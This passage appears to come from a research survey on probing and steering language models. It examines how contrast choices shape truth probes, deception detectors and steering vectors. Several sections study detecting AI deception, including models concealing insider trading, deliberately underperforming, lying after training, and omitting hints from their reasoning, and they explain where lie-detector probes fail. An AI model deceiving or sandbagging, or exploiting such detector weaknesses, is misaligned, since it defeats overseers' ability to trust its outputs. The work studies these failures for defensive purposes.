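One of these data sets was COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. For example, given that a bar closed, the model must choose between "It was crowded" and "It was 3 AM" as the cause. CCS had a median accuracy of 55% at the answer word, and two eigenvalues stood out. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores on the top direction and found that it tracked sentiment. One option in a pair was often more pleasant than the other. For instance, after a host serves dinner, the two options are that the guests go hungry or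 that they are gracious. The pairs therefore contrasted good events with bad ones as well as plausible answers with implausible ones.

The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs. The model therefore represented the distinction, but the pairs made sentiment more prominent. Schouten and Bloem could tell from the eigenvalues that the pairs contained more than one contrast, but they had to read examples and compare the scores with known answers to find out which direction was which.

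They also deliberately varied two features by writing four statements for each city, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not". Changing only the country reverses a statement's truth. Adding only "not" reverses its truth and also makes it negative. Changing both affects only whether the statement is negative. When the researchers combined all six possible pairs, the leading direction separated true statements from false ones. Another separated statements with "not" from those without it, and a third separated statements naming the right country from those naming the wrong one. If they had used only pairs that differ in nothing but "not", every pair would have differed in both truth and negation.

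### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still build on CCS. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), for example, uses CCS's contrast pairs and losses to develop new measures of how robust a model's latent knowledge is. But results on newer models have confirmed the main objection from 2023, that a label-free method tends to find whatever is most prominent.

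Canavan and colleagues tested this with less artificial distractors than "Banana". In one experiment, the prompt contained a math problem with a correct and an incorrect solution. They added a sentence in which a professor gives one of the two answers, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and changing its tense changed them by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion is more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense.

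They also used political statements that people had rated for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, the methods mostly predicted its leaning, as intended. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, almost all of them still predicted leaning better than accuracy. Answering a factual question with "true" in one version and "false" in the other did not make truth the main difference between the versions.

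The same problem affected probes trained with labels on an easy task, so missing labels are not the only cause. Canavan and colleagues tried combining the CCS loss on the target questions with labelled examples from the easy task, and they tried averaging many probes. These changes helped in some tests but not reliably.

Another label-free approach uses a model's outputs instead of its activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm that searches for a logically consistent set of labels that the model can predict from one another. To find its limits, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked models only which of two poems was better. The algorithm did no better than guessing. The word "sun" was easy to detect, but nothing in the question or the pairs marked it as the intended difference.

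Such failures are easy to see on a test set with known answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that the failures could go unnoticed where people can't check the answers, which is where a method without labels would be most useful. A probe that measures political leaning or a professor's opinion can still have a low loss and produce confident, consistent outputs.

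## Truth and deception probes tested on contrasts they were not trained on

When researchers have labelled examples, they can choose a probe's contrast directly, then use a transfer test to check which concept it isolated. They train the probe on one contrast and test it on another, where the intended concept still separates the two sides but a suspected substitute either doesn't separate them or separates them the other way round.

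Suppose a model has two features for statements about cities and countries. "True" is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. "Associated" is 2 if the city and the country are often mentioned together and −2 if they aren't, whether or not the statement contains "not".

| Statement | Position | Trained on affirmative statements: (1, 2) | Trained on all four: (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
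| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe trained on the two affirmative statements ranks the negated ones backwards, with an AUROC of 0. This is more informative than an AUROC of 0.5, which would show only that what the probe detects doesn't differ between the new classes. Because the probe still separates the classes, but in reverse, it must rely on something that reverses between the two contrasts.

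Successful transfer is harder to interpret than failure, because a high score on a new contrast can mean either that both contrasts isolate the same concept or that they share a confound. For example, a probe that detects word association instead of truth would transfer perfectly to statements such as "The Spanish word 'gato' means 'cat'", because the words in the true ones are associated too.

Researchers have also put very different things on the "false" side of truth and deception probes:

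| Negatives | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong facts | "Paris is in Japan" |
| Denials of facts | "Paris is not in France" |
| Improbable text | A passage that ends in an unlikely word |
| Everything that isn't true | Wrong facts, plus claims about invented cities |
| Facts stated under a dishonest instruction | "Paris is in France", from a model told to be deceptive |
| Replies that contradict the model's usual answer | A flat-earther character's denial that the Earth is round |

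### Negation

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained an early truth probe, a small neural network, on statements about topics such as animals, companies and inventions. It did well on topics left out of training, which seemed to show that it had found something general. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) rebuilt the probes on LLaMA 30b and got similar results, with 81% to 83% accuracy on scientific facts and 72% to 77% on companies, depending on the layer.

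They then inserted negations, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41% on the negated facts and 43–56% on the negated companies. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%. Changing the topic had still contrasted true and false affirmative statements, so it couldn't show whether a probe worked only on affirmative statements.

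Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that better data can't remove the problem entirely, because researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of. On such statements, "true" nearly always coincides with "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify" and "true or asserted in textbooks", so a probe for any of these would do as well as a probe for truth.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) were more optimistic in *The Geometry of Truth*. They built sets of simple statements about the locations of cities, Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers, each with a counterpart that negated or reversed the relation. They tested probes on three sizes of LLaMA-2. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction to "x is smaller than y" statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both sets separated along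 a common direction.

These results are easier to interpret alongside a baseline that uses only the wording of the statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained such a classifier on "larger than" statements and tested it on "smaller than" statements, where it got 0% right. It had presumably learned that statements starting with a high number are true, but the reverse holds in the new set. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model got 7%, little better than the baseline. The probe on the larger model got 55%, which is near chance but far above the baseline.

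When the training data included both number sets, probes on both models scored 97% on Spanish vocabulary, compared with 49% for a baseline that used only the wording. The transfer is impressive because number comparisons and translations share few words. But the baseline can't rule out that the probes rely on some other feature the models compute, such as how probable a statement is.

### A direction that flips

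In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained the negation failures with two directions instead of one. True and false statements differ along a general truth direction *g* and also along a direction *s* whose sign depends on whether the statement contains a negation. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Then

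activation = average + τ*g* + τ*ps*

For affirmative statements, true minus false is 2(*g* + *s*). For negated statements it is 2(*g* − *s*). If *g* and *s* are perpendicular, the cosine between these two differences is

(|*g*|² − |*s*|²) / (|*g*|² + |*s*|²)

In the Paris example, *g* is (1, 0) and *s* is (0, 2), which gives a cosine of −0.6. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels *s* and leaves *g*.

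The formula also accounts for a pattern Marks and Tegmark saw across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model. In early layers, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions then became perpendicular and finally aligned, as they would if *g* grew from shorter than *s* to longer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found the same progression with probes trained on the simplest affirmative facts. These probes separated true from false almost perfectly on new facts of that kind from layer 4 on. On the negated versions, their AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, but they transferred well in the middle layers. A researcher who chose a layer by its score on the training contrast could therefore pick one where the probe ranks false negations above true ones.

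Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in four models from different developers, including Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B. A classifier built on them reached 94% accuracy both on factual statements and on lies that models had told in more realistic scenarios. This supports the recovery view that a well-designed contrast finds a direction the model already has. The design matters because a probe trained only on affirmative statements has no data that could separate *g* from *s*, so it mixes them.

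### True or merely probable

The answer-basin study showed that a probe trained on correct and wrong answers can end up measuring how probable they are. The same confound exists in simple statements of fact. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gave it was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish vocabulary. For the negated versions it was −0.63 and −0.89, because the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in".

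Marks and Tegmark used this reversal as a transfer test. They trained probes to distinguish passages ending in the most likely token from those ending in the 100th most likely, with no facts involved. These probes separated true from false statements well on Spanish vocabulary, but did worse than chance on sets where the false statements were more probable. A probe that works on both affirmative and negated statements can't be measuring probability alone.

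Causal tests separated truth from probability less clearly. Marks and Tegmark added a direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations and measured how far this moved the model's judgment of a false Spanish translation towards its judgment of a true one. The difference-in-means direction from affirmative and negated city statements moved it 85% of the way, and the one from likely and unlikely text moved it 70%. Truth and probability are almost interchangeable in the Spanish set, so success there is weak evidence about which one a direction represents.

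### Neither true nor false

A probe trained on true and false statements also scores every other input on the same true-to-false scale. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested how such probes score statements that a model can't know anything about. Its roughly 22,700 statements cover cities, medicines and word meanings, and more than a quarter of them concern invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

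One study tested probes on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The probes included a difference in means and the two-direction method of Bürger and colleagues, each with an added rule that returned "neither" when the score didn't clearly favour true or false. Even so, the probes often confidently labelled the invented statements as true or false. Last-token probes also assigned confident truth values to words such as "the" and "city", which come before the sentence makes a claim.

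Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's alternative uses three probes, which separate true statements, false statements and statements that are neither true nor false, each from the other two kinds. It treats a sentence as a bag of tokens and learns which tokens carry the signal, on the assumption that "The city of Riga is in" has no truth value until "Latvia" is added. This method classified the three kinds of statement better than the two-sided probes and transferred better between topics.

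They also report that the "true" and "false" directions were far from exact opposites, and conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. However, the choice of contrast class could produce this result by itself. Suppose truth and falsehood are perfect opposites, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while statements about invented things sit at (0, 3) because the second feature detects unfamiliar names. With equal numbers of each, a difference in means gives

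- true minus the rest: (1.5, −1.5)
- false minus the rest: (−1.5, −1.5)

These directions are perpendicular, although truth and falsehood lie on a single line in this model. Both probes have the invented statements among their negatives, so both learn to score unfamiliar names low. The unfamiliar names may also explain part of the distinct "neither" signal, since invented names differ from real ones in more ways than the model's lack of knowledge about them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say their invented statements need further validation, and suggest facts from after a model's training as a more natural test.

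### Told to be dishonest

Even a perfect truth probe wouldn't be a deception probe. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some open models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A model can also say something false by mistake, which isn't deception.

Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors therefore targeted the intention to deceive in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). In their best-known design, they supply the same factual sentence as the model's reply to two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a dishonest person. They then train a logistic regression to predict the instruction from the activation at each token. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe is trained on text such as "The blue whale is the", which is not yet true or false.

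The probe transferred well to situations very different from its training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed. The probe also sometimes flagged honest replies, and later work found false alarms on fiction and role-play. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* cites a similar finding from *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* (Levy, 2024), where a related probe caught most lies but seemed to separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

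One of their examples shows how the training contrast can cause a false alarm. The prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. In the training pairs, the prompt called for deception in every dishonest example and in no honest one, so nothing in them separated deception by the model from a prompt that calls for it.

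Natarajan and colleagues measured how much each part of this recipe matters by training 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

They conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than content. The result is consistent with that, but also with a probe that detects something else about the instructions. The facts are the same on both sides and largely cancel, which leaves the instructions as the contrast, so it is unsurprising that they mattered most. Noël found in a study of evaluation awareness that two wordings of the same announcement can give quite different directions, so part of the 70.6% may come from wording.

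The best instructions varied with the kind of deception. On MASK questions, where a model is under pressure to contradict what it knows, the original pair reached an AUROC of 0.374, while a pair about lying under pressure reached 0.697. On average over ten data sets, the original pair scored 0.689, the best single pair chosen in advance scored 0.721, and the best pair for each data set scored 0.797. The last figure partly reflects luck, because the researchers picked each best pair after seeing the scores. But when they chose on half of a data set and tested on the other half, the same pair came first 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance.

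Training on matched pairs did not guarantee that a probe would be among the best at detecting the kind of deception it was trained for. In synthetic tests of 16 kinds of deception, the probe trained for the kind being tested ranked in the top three for eight of them.

### The same persona on both sides

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compared probes trained on many different contrasts. They asked three models nearly 1,500 yes-or-no questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in the role of a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a citizen of Orwell's Oceania. They count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says, even if it fits the character.

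Most earlier probes separated true replies from false ones well. But every false reply followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The true reply was also more probable in 83% of pairs. The researchers therefore put both replies after the same character prompt, which makes the true reply less probable and means that it disobeys the prompt.

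A second test separated obedience from truth. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true reply gives 13 in round brackets, and the false reply gives 11 in square brackets. The table shows AUROCs for probes on Llama 3.3 70B ranking true replies above false ones.

| Training contrast | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, with negations | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
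| Honest and dishonest instructions, same facts | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and deceptive characters in short scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" after honest and dishonest answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| True and false statements, with forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

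When the prompts differed, the instruction probe and the "Did you lie?" probe looked about as good as the others. Both fell below chance when the prompt was the same, so much of their earlier success must have come from a confound that the training and test data shared.

The obedience test reversed every earlier probe in the table, including the one trained on plain facts. That probe's training examples begin with a request to state a fact, so a false statement is also a disobedient one. More examples of the same contrast can't separate two features that always occur together. The probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt had by far the most data, almost 130,000 replies, and the lowest score.

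The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data add questions for which the prompt demands the wrong answer, such as "No" to whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" then counts as true although it disobeys the prompt, so these examples serve as matched negatives. The researchers point out that the perfect obedience score is unsurprising because they designed the training data to achieve it. The 0.976 with character prompts is better evidence because the training data contained no characters, although true replies disobey the prompt in that test too.

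The format of the text can matter as much as its facts. A probe trained on the same facts and negations without the chat format reached 0.628 on the replies with different prompts, compared with 0.899 for the chat version. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) likewise found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that end on a lie but poorly to longer ones.

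### Do wider contrasts converge?

An optimistic explanation is that every failure so far came from a contrast that was too narrow. Adding negations fixed the probes that had learned association, and adding forced wrong answers fixed those that had learned obedience. Liu, Chen and colleagues found in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) that probes trained on a single data set lost about 25% accuracy on unfamiliar ones, while probes trained on more than 40 varied data sets transferred robustly to new tasks.

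In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. But it did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on cases where the model changed its answer to please a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all of these cases together did well on each of them, so the researchers argue that a general truth direction exists even when training on a narrow contrast fails to find it.

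A probe that succeeds after joint training on several kinds of truth has not necessarily found a feature they share. Suppose a model represents factual truth on one axis and honesty towards a confident user on another, unrelated axis. The direction (1, 1) mixes the two and separates both kinds of example, although no single feature does. A better test leaves one kind out of training, as Liu and colleagues did with whole tasks. Ying and colleagues consider the possibility of such a mixture. They also found narrow directions that worked for one kind of truth and were near chance on the rest, so they argue that general and specific directions coexist.

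A cosine that weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98), while ordinary cosine similarity did much worse (R² = 0.56). The weighted cosine is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data, so its success partly follows from its definition. If one probe separates the test classes, another that gives similar scores will separate them too. Even so, the gap between the two measures is another reason to compare probes by their scores on new inputs as well as by their ordinary cosine.

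Transfer also depends on the model. In the base version of Llama 70B, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth reached 0.74 on the replies that pleased the user. Such probes reached only 0.62 in the chat version, which its developers had trained further to be an assistant. The contrasts were the same, so the further training must have changed how the model represents them.

A more basic obstacle to convergence is that researchers disagree about the labels. Ying and colleagues include examples in which the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and they count a *true* statement as the lie because the user expected a false one. Von Klinski and colleagues label almost the same situation the opposite way, so no probe can match both sets of labels. When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on these examples alone, it scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. Reversing the labels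 would change that score to about 0.72.

The choice also affects what their joint probe may have learned. The probe has to score true statements high in ordinary text and low after a request for dishonesty, and a probe that detected obedience to the prompt would do the same. Obedience can't be the whole explanation, since the examples of pleasing a user fit it less neatly. Running the joint probe on the bracket test would show how closely it tracks obedience.

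On a pessimistic reading, each repair removes only a confound that somebody has already found. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for known confounds almost perfectly, but still scored 0.171 when true and false replies followed the same character prompt. Something else was reversing its scores, and the researchers don't know what. Isolating the intended difference doesn't guarantee transfer either. Ribeiro and colleagues built a direction from pairs of programs that differed only in a planted fault. On one benchmark, it separated such pairs accurately but failed to pick out the correct programs among the benchmark's own candidates.

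Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on lies that no prompt had asked for. They trained 13 models to lie and looked in the models' written reasoning for evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. When a prompt requested the lie, detectors worked better on more capable models. When training had produced the lying, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. The detectors may have relied partly on the request, which is absent from the second kind of lie. But training a model to lie may also change how it represents lying, and the drop in score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

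## Steering vectors: how the subtracted baseline shapes the effect

A lie detector can reach a high AUROC by reading something that has no influence on what the model writes. Steering tests for that influence directly. If adding a direction to a model's activations changes its replies, the direction affects the computation that produces them. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) argues that steering therefore establishes causality, at least in the contexts a study examines.

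A steering vector's label may describe only part of what the vector adds. If the happy messages in a contrast contain more exclamation marks than the sad ones, the vector adds both a happier mood and more exclamation marks. A reader may then find the steered replies happier because of the punctuation.

What else the vector adds depends on what researchers subtract. The table shows five baselines, with *a*(…) standing for the activation for a text.

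| Method | Steering vector | What should cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | *a*("Love") − *a*("Hate") | Whatever two short prompts share |
| Contrastive activation addition | Average of *a*(question + matching answer) − *a*(question + other answer) | The question |
| Mean-centring | Average over target texts − average over general text | Whatever all text shares |
| Whole data set | Average over passages with the behaviour − average over all passages | Whatever is typical of the data set |
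| Word list | *a*("Tell me about oceans") − average of *a*("Tell me about …") over other words | The prompt, and being a word in it |

### A single pair of prompts

Activation addition needs only two prompts. Turner and colleagues ran GPT-2-XL on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at a chosen layer, multiplied the result by a strength, and added it to the activations at the start of the user's prompt. The model normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector added, it continued with "you are so beautiful".

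Love and hate are opposites, so the result doesn't show whether the vector added love, removed hate or did both. For "weddings", which has no opposite, Turner and colleagues subtracted a blank prompt. At the best layer, more than 90% of the steered completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. Subtracting a blank prompt leaves in everything about "weddings", including that it is an English noun, so the vector could have had many other effects. But the words whose probability rose most were mainly about weddings, and the model's answers to factual questions hardly changed.

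Another of their wedding vectors comes from "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Both sentences mention weddings, but the topic doesn't cancel, because the method subtracts activations position by position. The computed contrast can therefore differ from the one a researcher sees in the sentences, which here is only the negation. If each word is one token, "do not" shifts the rest of the second sentence by two positions, so "weddings" in the first lines up with "talk" in the second. The vector adds "weddings" at the fourth position and subtracts it at the sixth, and the steered model did talk about weddings.

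Turner and colleagues found their example pairs by trying contrasts until some worked, and they show the most compelling of three completions. These examples show that such control is possible, but not how often a sensible-looking contrast works. Their larger tests had smaller effects. When the language model OPT continued negative film reviews, "Love" minus "Hate" or a similar vector raised the share of positive continuations from 44.5% to 56.4%, and the text became less fluent.

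### General text as the baseline

For some targets, such as the style of fantasy stories, it is hard to think of an opposite. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, therefore start from a set of target texts and subtract the average activation for a sample of general text. Their reason is that a language model's activations aren't spread around zero. They share a large offset, so each activation can be written as

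*x*ᵢ = αᵢ*f* + *b* + *v*ᵢ

where *f* is the behaviour that the target texts have in common, αᵢ is its strength in text *i*, *b* is the offset and *v*ᵢ is whatever is particular to that text. If the particular parts average out to zero, the average over the target texts is α*f* + *b*. The average over general text is approximately *b*, so subtracting it leaves α*f*.

Without the subtraction, the offset dominates. Jorgensen and colleagues listed the words that best match each genre's average activation in GPT-2 XL. Fantasy, science fiction and sport had the same top five words, starting with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "triumph".

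The offset *b* matters more for steering than for detection. Including *b* in a probe adds about the same amount to every input's score, so adjusting the threshold can correct for it. But a steering vector that includes *b* also pushes every activation in a direction unrelated to the genre.

The derivation treats everything except *f* and *b* as noise that averages out, but the target texts may share more than their genre. Suppose the axes are "offset", "story", "fantasy" and "sport". Fantasy stories are at (20, 3, 2, 0), sports stories at (20, 3, 0, 2) and general text at (20, 0, 0, 0).

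| Baseline | Fantasy vector | Sports vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (20, 3, 2, 0) | (20, 3, 0, 2) | 0.99 |
| General text | (0, 3, 2, 0) | (0, 3, 0, 2) | 0.69 |
| The other genre | (0, 0, 2, −2) | (0, 0, −2, 2) | −1 |

When the baseline is general text, the largest component of the "fantasy" vector is "story". That does little harm if the prompt is already a story, as it was in these experiments. But if the same vector were added to a request for a recipe, the model might write a story about cooking that has no magic in it.

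Jorgensen and colleagues also built vectors for simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, by averaging activations over worked examples. In GPT-J-6B, steering at one layer gave 45.7% accuracy on six such tasks with centring and 29.2% without it. Most of the gain came from two tasks, capitals and English-to-French translation. Centring didn't help at every layer, and the size of the offset at a layer didn't seem to predict how much centring helped there, so removing the offset may not fully explain the gain.

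They suggest that subtracting an opposite may work partly because it also removes the offset *b*, which "Love" and "Hate" share. Subtracting any other text would also remove *b*, so a successful Love-minus-Hate vector is weak evidence that "Hate" in particular was a good choice.

### The whole data set and lists of words

Venhoff and colleagues used a narrower baseline, the average activation over all the reasoning in their data set. They had GPT-4o label passages in which a model backtracks, expresses uncertainty, tests an example or adds outside knowledge. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations over the token just before each passage and the passage's first few tokens, then subtracted the overall average. Subtracting this baseline shortens the vectors, but they rescaled each one to the length of the average activation, so the shortening doesn't weaken the steering.

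A behaviour often begins with the same word, such as "Wait" for backtracking, and subtracting this baseline doesn't remove that word's influence from the steering vector. Venhoff and colleagues found that some early-layer vectors closely resembled the model's vectors for individual tokens, so they partly dealt with the problem by steering at later layers.

The word-list baseline comes from the concept-injection experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, where it is the average across 100 other words. The researchers subtract this baseline, add the resulting vector while the model is doing something else, and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. A report counts only if its content fits the injected word.

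The particular choice of 100 random words should make little difference. If each word lies a typical distance *D* from the average of the vocabulary, the average of 100 random words lies about *D*/10 from it. Two vectors for "oceans" built with separate random lists would then have a cosine of about 0.99. The kind of words in the list could matter much more, since subtracting the average of 100 animal words would remove "animal" from the vector for "cat". Injecting the "cat" vectors from the random and animal baselines and comparing the reports would show whether a model that says it is thinking about cats is responding to "cat" specifically or mostly to "animal".

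### The answer word inside the vector

Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery and co-authors introduced, uses many questions with two answers each. One answer matches the target behaviour and the other doesn't. The steering vector is

*v* = (1/*N*) × the sum over questions of [*a*(question, matching answer) − *a*(question, other answer)]

Both texts contain the same question, so its contribution cancels when one text's activations are subtracted from the other's. But the answers differ in wording as well as in the behaviour they express. For example, the conscientious answer to "Do you check your work twice?" is "Yes", while the conscientious answer to "Do you leave things to the last minute?" is "No". Let *t* be the activation for the word "Yes" minus the activation for "No", and let *b* be the difference due to the behaviour. The first question gives *b* + *t* and the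 second gives *b* − *t*.

If a fraction *q* of the questions have "Yes" as the matching answer, the steering vector is

*v* = *b* + (2*q* − 1)*t*

so the answer word cancels exactly when *q* is one half. The same holds for "A" and "B". Take *b* = (0, 1) and *t* = (3, 0), which makes the word three times as prominent as the behaviour. A balanced set gives (0, 1). With 60% "Yes" the vector is (0.6, 1), which has a cosine of 0.86 with the behaviour. With 90% it is (2.4, 1), and the cosine falls to 0.38. Steering with that vector would mostly make the model say "Yes".

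Balance removes the answer word from the average but not from the individual differences, which are (3, 1) for half the questions and (−3, 1) for the rest. These differences vary only along the first axis, so PCA would return (1, 0), the "Yes"-versus-"No" direction, even though the average of the same data isolates the behaviour perfectly. Skipping the centring step wouldn't help, because the squared size of the differences is 9 along the word axis and only 1 along the behaviour axis. The answer word also lowers measures of agreement. Each difference has a cosine of only 0.32 with the steering vector, although the behaviour component is the same in every pair.

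In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) found this split in real activations from six data sets of yes-or-no questions about a model's personality, with about 700 pairs each. In every data set, the differences formed two clusters of 350, one for each matching answer, and the same pairs clustered together at all 32 layers. The axis between the clusters carried almost no information about which answer showed the behaviour.

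Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues wanted to choose which layer to steer. Their method measures how widely the differences are scattered, using the total length of the shortest network that connects them all. The gap between the clusters adds to that length, so the score partly reflects the answer words. An earlier method scores how well each layer separates the two sets of activations. The answer words affect that score to the extent that they add scatter along the steering direction. When the researchers removed the word axis as a check, their method still preferred the same five layers on one data set.

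Researchers can also cancel the answer word's effect when the answers aren't balanced. They average the "Yes" questions and the "No" questions separately, then average the two results. This gives ½[(*b* + *t*) + (*b* − *t*)] = *b* for any *q*, provided that the behaviour term *b* is the same in both groups. The normalising step in contrast-consistent search also removes the answer word.

### Do different contrasts give one direction?

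Two studies compared steering vectors built in different ways, and both found that quite different directions had similar effects. The recovery view suggests instead that a model has one direction for a behaviour, in which case all good contrasts for that behaviour should produce the same direction.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built CAA vectors for Llama 2-7B-Chat from 36 data sets, using seven kinds of prompt. The prompts ended in the answer, began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, included five worked examples, or combined these features. For the same data set, cosine similarities between vectors from different kinds of prompt ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet they all moved the model's answers towards the behaviour on average, and none was clearly better.

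Some of the lowest cosines arise because the activations come from different token positions. In prompts that include the answer, the activation comes from the answer word itself, while in the others it comes from the token before the answer, when the model is still computing it. Even among prompts that include the answer, cosines went as low as 0.25.

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, studied whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or a hidden line of metadata. They then built vectors that should make the models acknowledge the hint, using four methods:

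- **Contrastive:** reasoning that mentions the hint minus reasoning that doesn't, both written by the model.
- **Synthetic:** the same contrast with text from templates.
- **Specific optimisation:** a vector adjusted step by step until the model becomes likely to write a sentence that mentions the hint.
- **Generic optimisation:** the same procedure with a sentence about considering any hints in the problem.

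Only Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the models, responded reliably. On general-knowledge questions from MMLU, the contrastive vector raised the share of reasoning that mentioned the professor from 62% to 89%, and all four methods raised it by 24 to 28 percentage points. The researchers compared the directions on another question set, GPQA, which covers graduate-level science.

| Vectors compared (GPQA, professor's opinion) | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | Gemma-3 12B |
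|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive and synthetic | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| Specific and generic optimisation | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Contrastive and specific optimisation | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Contrastive and generic optimisation | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.03 |

They conclude that similar behaviour doesn't require a shared direction. This table is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because the clear effects and the cosines come from different questions. On the GPQA questions with the professor's opinion, the contrastive vector raised acknowledgment in Gemma-3 12B by only 6 points, with a margin of error of 9. Vectors that barely change behaviour can have similar effects whatever their directions. Comparing the four MMLU vectors with one another would be a better test.

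As in the concept test, perpendicular vectors can act through the same direction, *u*. If two vectors each have a cosine of *c* with *u*, the cosine between them can be as low as 2*c*² − 1. This is zero at *c* = 0.71, so two perpendicular vectors can each have up to 71% of the effect that *u* would have at the same length. To check this, one can add two equally effective perpendicular vectors and scale the sum back to the original length. If their effects simply add, the result should work about 41% better than either vector alone.

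Another reason for caution is that tripling the steering strength barely changed the result on MMLU, where the gains were 28, 26 and 28 points. If the model responded in proportion to the amount of a concept, the gain should have grown until nearly every answer mentioned the hint. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any direction.

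### Different hints and data sets

Changing the hint changed the direction less than changing the method did. With the templates, and at one common layer, vectors for the four kinds of hint had average cosines of 0.88, 0.71 and 0.88 in the three models. Part of that agreement may come from the templates' shared wording. The agreement also doesn't predict whether steering works, since the two smaller models hardly responded to it.

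The contrastive vectors were less similar to one another. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, while the vector for a hint about the grading code had slightly negative cosines with the other three. But each vector came from a different layer, ranging from the seventh to the forty-first, and Henry's results on 29 models show that a direction can change a lot between layers.

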